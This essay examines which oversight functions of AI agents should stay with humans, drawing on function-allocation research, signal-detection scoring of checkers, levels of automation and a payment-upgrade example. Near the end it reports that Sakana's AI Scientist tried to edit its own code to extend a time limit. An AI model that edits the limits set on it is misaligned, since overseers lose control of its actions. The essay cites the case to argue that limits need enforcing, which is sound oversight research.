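# Which oversight functions should stay with humans as AI agents take over work

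## What overseeing an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal from a person, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a set of files or a command line. A chatbot leaves the user to act on its answer, whereas an agent edits the file, sends the message or places the order itself. The people who used to do that work now supervise it, and the agent may run for hours before anyone looks at the result.

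Researchers call this supervision human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. By this definition, oversight is good if it makes harm rarer or less severe, so watching a dashboard all day is not enough on its own.

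Before AI agents, the engineer Thomas Sheridan described how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. He split the work into five stages: plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor the machine, intervene if necessary, and learn from what happened. Those machines mostly followed instructions that people had spelled out. An AI agent works out much of the method itself, so its supervisor has more to check.

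### One job from start to finish

Suppose a company takes card payments through software that its supplier will soon stop supporting. An engineer asks an agent to upgrade it. The agent reads the existing code and proposes a plan: change the payment code in forty files, alter the database table that records refunds, run the tests, and release the new version to customers. Then it starts work. The engineer can act at five points.

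In goal setting, the engineer decides what the agent should do and where it must stop before it starts work. Prices and customer records should stay as they are. The agent may read the live database but needs permission to change it. The job ends when a set of test payments and refunds goes through. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. One developer usually wrote down the situation, the success criteria and the cautions in advance. The developers could often skip translating a plan into commands for the machine, as Sheridan's supervisor had to do, because the agent worked directly from the plan.

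While the agent works, the engineer can follow its log of commands and file changes and look for anything out of place. This anomaly detection could include noticing that the agent has started rewriting the code that calculates sales tax when nobody asked it to. The developers whom Park and colleagues observed did this on and off. One read the log for a bit, did something else, and stopped the agent if a later look showed something badly wrong, while another watched YouTube. Park and colleagues came to treat waiting as a separate stage. They also studied discussions among developers on Reddit, and in a first batch of 30 threads they marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work and 73 about monitoring work in progress. The gap is consistent with how loosely some of the 19 developers watched, although forum posts are a poor guide to how people spend their time.

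Some steps should be checked before they happen. When the agent reaches the change to the live refunds table, it can pause and show the engineer a permission prompt, a message with the choice to approve or refuse that one action. This decision is called authorization. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that requiring authorization for every action defeats the point of delegating. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she reviews every action in real time, she is back to making each decision herself. She could save that effort by looking only at overall patterns, but then she may see a problem only after it has done harm. Somebody therefore has to choose which actions need a prompt.

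If refunds begin to fail halfway through the release, the engineer can stop the agent, perhaps with a single command, but the company still has a half-upgraded payment system and customers waiting for their money. Someone has to finish the upgrade or undo it by hand. This function is called takeover. Gaube and colleagues list what a person needs in order to intervene: the authority to act, the skill, the willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with anyone who shares the duty. A workable intervention must also exist at that moment. Takeover was much less demanding for the developers in the study by Park and colleagues than it would be during a failing release, because they stepped in after the agent had finished, mostly to make corrections that they could make faster than they could explain.

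When the agent reports that the upgrade is complete, the engineer can do a post-hoc audit by reading the changed code, rerunning the tests and comparing a day's payments with the bank's records. Even a carefully planned job needs this audit. One developer told Park and colleagues that a plan cannot include everything its writer intends, so the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and the guesses only show in the finished work. Audits can also cover many jobs at once. Gaube and colleagues describe a slower layer of oversight that uses data from days or weeks, which could reveal, for instance, that agents handle most upgrades well but keep mishandling refunds.

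The five functions can be divided among several people. An engineer might watch the log while a finance manager authorizes changes to live payments and a compliance officer audits the result. But when Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring system, they found by writing down the roles that responsibility could be left with neither of two official overseers.

Other researchers divide the work differently. Park and colleagues list seven stages, with no separate step for approving a single action. Approval should be listed separately because the person has to judge the action before seeing any of its effects, while the agent waits.

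### How much there is to oversee

All five functions use up human attention, which has already run short in at least one workplace. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced.

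*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), 박정환's Korean summary of the study, defines both sides of the six-to-one ratio. The agent side covers sessions that employees ran themselves and adds up the hours of subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts, so ten helpers running for an hour count as ten hours. It excludes any wait longer than 30 minutes. The human side is the number of employees times 40 hours a week. The ratio therefore shows how much machine activity goes on in parallel. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account, the figure also leaves out fleets of agents that run with no employee directing them. The company's total machine activity is therefore higher than the ratio shows.

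The reading estimate assumes a speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) breaks it down by department. Reading one week of agent output would take a person 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours. At the assumed speed, 424 hours of reading is more than six million words.

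Nobody needs to read all of that. Much of it is presumably intermediate output, some of which an automated test can check. But 250 words a minute is a reading pace, and an engineer checking payment code line by line will go much slower.

Waiting for people also made up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents, for example by building monitoring tools or planning other agents' work, rose from 10% to 22%. An engineer whom Hochstein quotes compared the agents to children who ask with the same urgency for help with a juice box and a bleeding finger. A supervisor therefore has to prioritize the requests before judging any of them. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Hochstein fairly cautions that the study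 does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, so an idle agent may cost the company very little.

Anthropic is a single, unusual company: it sells the technology it was studying, it has "thoroughly molded its workflows around AI", and its staff tripled within a year. It published totals and charts without the underlying data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Agents are also much more common in software than elsewhere. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers another Anthropic analysis, in which software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took with tools through the company's public interface. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) offers a broader comparison, based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved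 reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. Other firms seem to be moving in the same direction, although all 58 are Claude customers and interviews cannot show how common the change is. The study of Anthropic's staff also found a fall in the share of junior technical hires, which could affect where later supervisors come from.

### Performance and authority

If attention is scarce, people cannot keep every function in every job, so someone has to choose which ones they keep. Engineers often describe the options as levels of automation, ranging from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. But a function can stay with a person for two quite different reasons, which discussions of oversight easily confuse.

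The performance question is whether a function is done best by a person, a machine, or the two combined. One could answer it with evidence, for example by planting faults in a hundred agent logs, giving the logs to engineers and to a monitoring program, and counting the faults each finds. People will not always do better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that companies often build AI systems to improve on human experts and then appoint those same experts to oversee the systems. The paper also cites cases in which human operators caught a machine's errors, so the answer probably depends on the function and the setting.

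*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* compared code that agents wrote with code that the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Employees deleted or reversed the two kinds of code at similar rates, so an engineer who overrules an agent cannot assume that the human version is better. This is limited evidence about performance, because code with a fault that nobody notices is not deleted or reversed for that fault.

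The authority question is who must hold a function, regardless of who performs it better. Suppose the payment upgrade would be safer if the company stopped taking payments for three hours on a Saturday. An agent might forecast the lost sales more accurately than any manager could, but the decision to accept the loss still belongs to someone who answers to the company's owners and customers. Baum and colleagues ask more generally which reasons an agent's behavior should follow, and on whose authority. Counting errors can't answer that question. Human oversight is also a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act.

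The two questions can have different answers within a single job. Software may be better at spotting failed refunds, while a manager still decides whether to suspend sales. The danger comes when a company gives someone formal authority over a function they cannot perform. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm but lack the means to prevent it. Authority seems worth very little when a manager approves whatever the software recommends, which is a good reason to measure how well people in these positions can judge.

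### Measuring how well a checker checks

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among many meaningless ones. The same approach works for authorization and audit. For example, a checker might review an agent's proposed actions one by one and either stop each action or let it pass. Stopping a harmful action is a hit, letting one pass is a miss, and stopping a harmless action is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the checker stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions stopped.

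Neither rate means much alone, because a checker can raise the hit rate just by stopping more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good from bad, called sensitivity, from the readiness to raise an alarm. (In medicine the same word means the hit rate alone.) The theory assumes that each action looks more or less suspicious to the checker. Harmless actions vary around one average level of suspicion and harmful actions around a higher one, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The checker stops everything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

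d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, positive numbers above that and negative numbers below. For a checker with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1.

A checker who rejects everything has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. d′ is undefined at these rates because z is infinite at 100%, but with 99% hits and 99% false alarms, d′ is 2.33 − 2.33 = 0. This checker cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and neither can one who approves everything.

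The table applies these figures to an invented batch of 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful.

| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 |
| Same sensitivity, quicker to object | 95% | 32% | 2.1 | 19 of 20 | 314 of 980 |
| Same sensitivity, slower to object | 50% | 1.7% | 2.1 | 10 of 20 | 17 of 980 |
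| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 |

Accuracy would be a misleading score here. The checker who approves everything judges 98% of the actions correctly, while the one in the worked example judges fewer than 90% correctly. Because harmful actions are rare, even a good checker raises mostly false alarms. In the worked example, only 16 of the 114 actions that trigger an alarm are harmful, so about six in seven alarms are false.

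The first three checkers are equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones and differ only in where they set the threshold. The second catches three more harmful actions than the first but interrupts 216 more harmless ones. Whether the second is better depends on how much a bad payment and an interruption each cost the company, which d′ does not measure.

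## How engineers decide which functions go to people

Function allocation means deciding, when designing a system, which functions go to people and which to machines. Engineers have had written methods for it since 1951, when the machines were radar sets and autopilots. These methods mostly deal with performance. Questions about authority came later, mainly from critics of the methods.

### The 1951 list

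The first method came from air traffic control. A US government board was planning new equipment and wanted psychologists to plan the accompanying research. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) considered four designs: fully automatic control, automatic control with people monitoring it, mostly automatic control with people performing the critical functions, and human control aided by better displays and computers. To choose among these, they compared what people and machines do well and summarized the comparison in eleven entries.

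| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
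| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

An engineer who uses the list literally describes a function, finds the ability it depends on, and gives the function to whichever side, human or machine, the ability is listed under. In the payment upgrade, the machine would rerun the same 500 tests, and a person would decide whether an odd run of refunds points to a deeper fault.

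The evidence behind the entries was uneven. Fitts and colleagues had measurements for speed. Pilots whom experimenters had blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft once they could see their instruments. Fitts and colleagues described some of their other statements as little better than informed opinion, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do.

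The chapter that contains the list also has rules that get much less attention. The best-informed person should make each decision, close to where the information arises. Nobody should carry too much of the load, and human tasks should be active and interesting enough to keep people alert. The group thought people were generally poor at monitoring and proposed that machines should monitor people instead, for example with equipment that makes it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

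The US Air Force has since equipped its fighters with something like this, a system that takes over the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the system has saved several lives but may also increase complacency, the tendency to check a machine less than its error rate warrants because it usually works. Companies that use AI agents often do the reverse and have a person watch the machine, which Fitts and colleagues considered one of the worst arrangements for keeping someone alert.

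### Ten levels of automation

The list gives only two answers for each function, person or machine. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who split supervision into five stages, needed something finer for undersea robots, which an operator steers from the surface while a computer handles part of the work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways to divide a decision between the two. In the form that later became standard, they are:

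1. The computer gives no help. The person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterward.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
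9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

For each decision, an engineer asks how far up the scale the computer may go. A permission prompt is level 5, where the agent waits for approval before it changes the refunds table. At level 6, the agent would announce that it will change the table in ten minutes unless somebody objects, so the change would go ahead even if the engineer was away.

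A single scale is crude, though. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much help the person gets with choosing, while levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person is told afterward. No level describes an agent that gathers all the evidence itself but leaves every choice to the engineer. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

### Four stages, with a level for each

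In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, published in 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system can be almost fully automatic at the first stage and almost manual at the third.

The designer proposes a level of automation for each stage, then evaluates how well people would perform. This evaluation covers their workload, complacency, skills, and situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to come next. If people would perform poorly, the designer changes the levels and repeats the evaluation. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. This process often produces a range of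 acceptable levels. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues favored high levels of automation for gathering and analyzing information, but for risky decisions they would go no higher than level 4, at which the computer suggests an action and the controller decides.

Here is the method applied to the agent that upgrades the payment software.

The agent acquires information by reading the code, searching the logs and opening the supplier's documentation. A high level of automation makes sense here because the agent reads much faster than the engineer, and the tests will reveal many of the files it misses. But an engineer who sees only a summary cannot tell what the agent skipped, so the engineer should have easy access to the original files and logs.

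In the analysis stage, the agent identifies the forty files that depend on the old software and works out what will break when they change. The level of automation can be high here too, if the agent shows which lines led it to each conclusion. The engineer can then check ten files to get a rough idea of how far to trust the rest.

No single level fits the deciding stage. If the agent picks a poor variable name in a test copy, someone can fix it in a minute, so level 7 is enough. A bad change to the live refunds table could leave customers without their money, so that decision belongs at level 4 or 5.

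**Acting.** The agent can run the command once the engineer has approved its exact text, because typing it by hand adds little except the chance of a mistake. But the live database may behave differently from the test copy, so the agent should halt if the command is about to alter 90,000 rows when the engineer expected 900.

The settings then need to be tested, and the test of human performance is easy to skip. Each setting may look reasonable alone, but together they could mean that the agent makes several hundred small decisions by itself and then asks the engineer to approve one large decision that depends on all of them. An engineer who has lost track by then would be approving it without really deciding. The remedy might be to lower the level of automation for a few early choices, such as how the new refunds table should work, even though the agent could make them well.

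The method also assumes that engineers can list the functions in advance, which was reasonable for an autopilot. But an AI agent chooses its steps as it works, so engineers have to set levels for kinds of action, such as anything that writes to the live database, and hope that these categories cover whatever the agent does.

The US Federal Aviation Administration applies a stricter test. *Automation*, a chapter of its design standard, lets designers automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement or situation awareness. Taken literally, the rule would forbid most delegation to AI agents, since people delegate to be less involved.

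### Putting a price on errors

The test of cost can be made exact for functions that consist of catching failures. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman applied the logic of signal detection to the choice between a human checker and an automatic one. The designer estimates how often each misses a failure, how often each raises a false alarm, what both kinds of error cost, and how common failures are. The checker with the better expected value gets the job. Leaving out the benefits of correct decisions, which the full method also includes, the expected cost of checking one action is:

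cost = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

where p is the share of actions that are harmful.

Suppose the first two checkers in the earlier table are an engineer (80% hits, 10% false alarms) and a monitoring program (95% and 32%), and 2% of actions are again harmful. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the engineer's errors cost an average of 0.004M + 0.098F per action, and the program's cost 0.001M + 0.314F. The two averages are equal when M is about 72 times F. If a false alarm wastes $5 of somebody's time, the program is the better choice when missing a harmful action would cost the company more than about $360.

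The answer depends on the base rate. If only 0.2% of actions were harmful, the break-even point would rise to about $3,700, because the program's extra false alarms would come with fewer extra catches. So the same company could sensibly have a program check payments and an engineer check changes to the help pages. Estimating the four rates reliably is much harder than doing this arithmetic, particularly for failures that nobody has seen yet.

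When a task demands a very fast response, engineers can decide who should do it without comparing accuracy. A chapter by Parasuraman and Evan Byrne on Taylor & Francis's site describes Toshiyuki Inagaki's analysis of emergencies in which a response only helps within a certain time, such as an engine failure just before the point in a takeoff when the pilot can no longer stop safely. If a person cannot respond effectively in time, the automation should have the task. An AI agent can delete a database table in under a second, too fast for a human monitor to stop it, so the safeguard has to be a permission prompt beforehand, a technical block, or a backup.

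### The 1951 list against the models of 2026

All of these methods require judging what people still do better than machines. The human column of the 1951 list is a natural place to start, but it is now badly out of date.

Machines have long been better than people at detecting faint signals. By the late 1970s, undersea television cameras could work in less light than the human eye needs. For long-term memory, neither has a clear advantage. A language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read, but an engineer may remember why the company abandoned a similar upgrade three years ago, and if nobody wrote that down, it isn't available to the agent. Improvising is a large part of what AI agents are built to do.

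Fitts and colleagues thought no one had built a machine that reasons inductively, by which they meant forming new principles from masses of data. Machine learning now does a version of this. The hardest intellectual work no longer separates people from machines either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, mentions gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

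That leaves perceiving patterns and exercising judgment. People still seem steadier than models at perception. Humanity's First Exam has 544 text and image questions that people can answer without expertise, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what color the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues ran them repeatedly on 18 models, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt or on a slightly different picture.

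*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Part of this drop is expected, because a system that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on visual tasks that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

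These scores make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that had already tripped at least one model on their panel, and they wanted failures that would look absurd to an onlooker. They also tested single questions, not agents at work. The scores still help in deciding which functions should go to people. An agent that clicks through web pages and reads charts from screenshots depends on the ability in which models are least reliable, so a person should probably look at the new refund page before customers do. An agent that reads only code and text logs depends on that ability much less.

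Judgment is harder to score. Fitts and colleagues used the word to mean drawing on similar experiences to handle a case that matches none of them exactly, and models now do much of that. In ordinary speech, judgment also includes deciding what matters and what risks are worth taking, which is partly a question of who has the authority to decide.

#### When the better performer changes within months

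Kelly and colleagues selected their questions in May and June 2026 using a panel of models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. By the time they published in November, each of the five best models could succeed at least once in every question family. If engineers assign a function to people because a model does it badly, that decision may therefore be out of date before those people finish training.

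When engineers assign a function to people because the agent does it badly, it makes sense to recheck that decision whenever the model changes. If a company has engineers inspect every page because the agent misreads layouts, it can keep the fifty pages on which the agent failed and test each new model on them. The function might move to the agent or back to people, since a new model can be better overall but worse at something specific. If a person has a function because of their authority, such as a finance manager who must accept the risk of suspending sales, a new model doesn't change the assignment.

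In economists' terms, the 1951 list compares absolute advantage, meaning who is better at each task. Under comparative advantage, a person who is worse at every task should still do the work where they lag least, because that frees the machine for work where its lead is larger. This gives people work only while machine time is scarce. In the study by Wilmers and colleagues, the scarce resource was human attention, so comparative advantage would reserve people for a few functions at most.

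The allocation of functions can also change during a job. The National Academies distinguish adaptive automation, where the system changes the level of automation, from adaptable automation, where the operator changes it. The few studies that compared the two generally found adaptable automation better for workload, task performance and user preference. However, overloaded operators may be too busy to hand tasks over to the system.

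### What happens when the automation fails

Parasuraman and colleagues told designers to predict how people would perform at each level of automation. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested how performance generally varies with automation by combining the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They ordered the experimental conditions by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages of a task or operates at a higher level within a stage.

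Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation clearly improved routine performance and, somewhat less consistently, reduced workload. It also lowered people's situation awareness and worsened performance when the automation failed. This pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when the machine selected the action rather than only analyzing information. The researchers concluded that designers cannot get both the best routine performance and the best recovery from one allocation of functions.

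In a weapons-control experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and in one condition the pilot kept the final decision to release the weapon. People responded faster to a monitoring task in that condition than under full automation. They also steered more accurately with either kind of automation than with none, so they still benefited from automation when they kept the release decision.

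An older study, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), fits less well with the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues found. Mica Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people perform a simulated control task at different levels of automation, with occasional failures. Automating the action helped most while everything worked, but hurt recovery when the automation failed. Automating the choice between options was associated with higher situation awareness and lower workload. The boundary is therefore a tendency across experiments and may not hold in every task.

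The larger challenge came from nuclear power, where Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning studied trained operators in a realistic control room simulation and did not find the predicted trade-off. They argued that a pattern based largely on simplified laboratory tasks might not carry over to complex work. This is a serious objection because plant operators have years of training and work in crews with procedures for failures, which students in short experiments lack.

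Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. They argued that it used poorly chosen automation and an unsuitable measure of situation awareness, did not measure routine performance, and may have had too few participants to detect a difference. They added that the operators' own ratings did support the effect. These points are fair, but they don't show that the effect exists in control rooms. It has good support in the laboratory, but whether it occurs among highly trained crews is unsettled.

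Most people who supervise AI agents are probably closer to the laboratory participants than to nuclear operators in how little they practice taking over. Nuclear operators rehearse failures in simulators, but few software engineers practice taking over a half-finished release from an agent. A coding agent that chooses and carries out its own changes is also well past the level of automation at which Onnasch and colleagues saw the harm begin. The National Academies committee likewise expected people to be least ready to step in when AI completes a whole function, from gathering data to acting. In the research it reviewed, intermediate levels of automation improved awareness, but generally not enough to solve the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who has been watching instead of doing intervenes slowly or poorly.

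A company can either keep the important choices with the engineer and accept slower upgrades, or automate fully to gain speed. If it automates fully, it should assume that the engineer will recover badly from a failure and provide a fallback that does not depend on them, such as an automatic return to the old version. It would be a mistake to automate fully and then name the engineer as the fallback.

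### Objections to comparing people with machines

Some critics object to comparing people with machines. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that the two are complementary and should not be compared. To compare them, an engineer has to describe a human function in terms that also fit a machine. But once engineers can describe a function that precisely, they can usually build a machine that performs it better than a person. This method therefore tends to leave people only the functions that nobody has managed to specify. Fitts himself noticed the same paradox in 1962.

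Jordan's alternative was to ask how the two could support each other. The earlier calculation shows how this might help. The engineer misses 20% of harmful actions and the program misses 5%, but if their errors are unrelated, only 1% get past both, so the engineer is worth keeping despite being the weaker checker. Using both also produces more false alarms. If either can stop an action, they will stop about 39% of the harmless ones. Their errors may well be related, for instance if the engineer checks less carefully because the program exists. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) cites research in which combinations of people and AI did not consistently outperform the stronger of the two, so complementarity has to be tested.

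In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected a different assumption, that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, so a designer can swap one for the other without changing the rest of the work. Automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unanticipated ones. For example, an engineer who wrote the refunds code knows where it is fragile. After agents have written it for a year, the same engineer has to learn this by reading the code, and may catch far fewer faults. The 80% hit rate that justified the allocation was measured before the allocation changed the engineer's job. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to stop asking who does what and instead ask how to make the machine a good team player.

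If they are right, a company cannot allocate functions by testing people and machines separately. It has to try the arrangement and test the people again after they have worked under it for some months. That is more expensive, but it seems to be the only way to find out whether the hit rate has fallen.

In 2014, Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett turned many such complaints into requirements. Every person and machine must be able to perform each function assigned to it, and to perform all of them together. The allocation must also involve realistic teamwork, suit the changing pace of the work, and be chosen deliberately. The second is the one requirement that can't be checked with a list, because an engineer may be able to read a log, approve a database change and inspect a web page, yet be unable to do all three for six agents at once.

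The functions given to a person should also form a coherent role. When designers automate whatever they can, people get what is left, such as a blurry screenshot, an unusual refund, or a prompt from a job they have never seen. Each task may suit human abilities, but together they can still make an incoherent role because the person doing them never sees enough of the work to understand it.

Feigh and Pritchett's other concern is responsibility without authority, where people answer for the result of a function they don't carry out themselves. If the agent has authority over the refunds table and the engineer is responsible for it, the engineer has to monitor the agent. The allocation chart shows that the function has moved to the machine but leaves out the engineer's new monitoring work.

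#### In defense of the list and the levels

Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the list in 2014, arguing that it works as a scientific theory. They said such a theory should be general, simple and roughly right, and that critics wrongly blame the list for leaving things out. In their view, it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate a task once a machine surpasses them at it. More detailed models cover narrower cases, and many have only been tried in laboratories. Engineers cannot use theories of teamwork and complementarity to decide whether to automate a given function. De Winter and Dodou also pointed out that the 1951 report contained warnings about failed takeovers and lost skills decades before its critics raised them.

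De Winter and Dodou conceded that some of the list's eleven entries no longer hold. Fitts was harsher, and in 1962 he called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". A bigger difficulty is that de Winter and Dodou defend the list as an explanation of what people automate, rather than as advice on what they should automate. A theory could correctly predict that companies will give agents the work and leave employees to monitor them, an outcome Fitts and his colleagues would have recognized but disliked.

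Critics have also called levels of automation unscientific and too rigid, and said that they treat people and machines as interchangeable. The National Academies committee sided with Kaber and Endsley, who replied that levels can change over time and give designers a systematic way to predict effects on people. Kaber still had doubts about how useful levels are in design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could address some of those doubts. In practice, a level describes a single decision reasonably well, but problems arise when a company uses one number to describe an entire job.

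### Scales for AI agents

Designers of AI agents have begun to write scales of their own. Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed one in 2025 with five levels, which they named after the role left to the user:

| User's role | How the work is shared | In the payment upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request | The engineer asks for one function at a time |
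| Collaborator | The two plan and work together, and control passes back and forth | The engineer rewrites the refunds code while the agent updates the tests |
| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks how long customers may wait for a refund |
| Approver | The agent works alone, and stops for risky or specified actions | The agent asks before it changes the live database |
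| Observer | The agent works alone while the user watches, perhaps with an emergency stop | The engineer sees the log and can halt the release |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can still have a user as its operator, and a weak one can run with only an observer, though it probably shouldn't. This distinction helps correct the habit of giving an agent more freedom whenever a better model comes out. Naming the human role also makes it harder to forget that someone has to fill it.

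But this scale, like the one from 1978, has only one dimension. During the upgrade, the engineer might be a consultant on the design of the refunds table, an approver for the live database and an observer of the tests. If a company labels the whole job "approver", it still hasn't said which actions need approval, or whether the approver will know enough to refuse. The scale is probably best applied separately to each kind of action, much as Parasuraman and colleagues used levels for each stage.

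### Counting future skill

Almost every method so far judges an allocation by how well the work goes now or at the next failure. Trifonov and Levit propose developmental function allocation, which also judges it by what people will still be able to do later. Fitts and colleagues had already noted that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control, and Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" made the concern famous in 1983. Trifonov and Levit add the requirement that designers specify and test retained skill alongside current output.

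The procedure was described mainly for education, but it also applies to work. Before handing over a task, the designer identifies the "consequential act", the part through which people develop the ability that matters. In a software upgrade, this might be working out why refunds fail when two payments arrive at once, and probably not typing the fix. The designer then asks who supplies the reasoning for that act, and what the person can do when equivalent help is unavailable. The abilities to check include understanding, justifying a choice, spotting errors, recovering from failures and adapting to a new case. Each needs a separate test, because someone may be able to explain the agent's repair but not rebuild it.

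Considering which skills people will need later can reverse an allocation that every other method supports. Suppose the agent diagnoses faults better and more cheaply than junior engineers do. Both the 1951 list and the expected-cost formula would assign diagnosis to the agent. But if the company will need senior engineers who can tell when an agent's diagnosis is wrong in five years, it may want juniors to diagnose one fault in ten before they see the agent's answer. Trifonov and Levit also warn that many small delegations, each efficient by itself, can add up to a shortage of people able to supervise the work or teach it.

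The position paper offers predictions that others have yet to test. It does not establish how much practice is enough, or whether one fault in ten would maintain anyone's skills. It accepts that people may lose nothing important by handing over routine calculation or transcription, and that giving direct help is sometimes better than withholding it. A company would have to work out which acts its future supervisors need to practice, and then pay for some work that an agent could have done faster.

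## Setting goals and limits before the agent starts

Goal setting is the only oversight function that people can perform while no agent is working or waiting for them, so an engineer can take an afternoon to do it. Mistakes at this stage also spread furthest, because the agent bases all its later work on them.

### From an aim to a test of success

In the payment upgrade, the engineer starts by telling the agent the aim, which is that customers can still pay and get refunds after the supplier's support ends. Knowing this helps the agent improvise when the supplier's documentation turns out to be wrong. If the instruction were only "Replace the old payment software," the agent could complete it while breaking refunds.

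The engineer then sets constraints, which are conditions that must hold however the agent does the work. For example, no customer may wait more than three days for a refund. Constraints are hard to list because the most important ones can seem too obvious to mention.

A constraint in the instructions works only if the agent follows it, whereas the surrounding software enforces a permission. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives an example from The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. In testing, when experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit doesn't reliably restrain an agent that can edit it, so the engineer should tell the agent not to write to the live database and also give it a read-only account.

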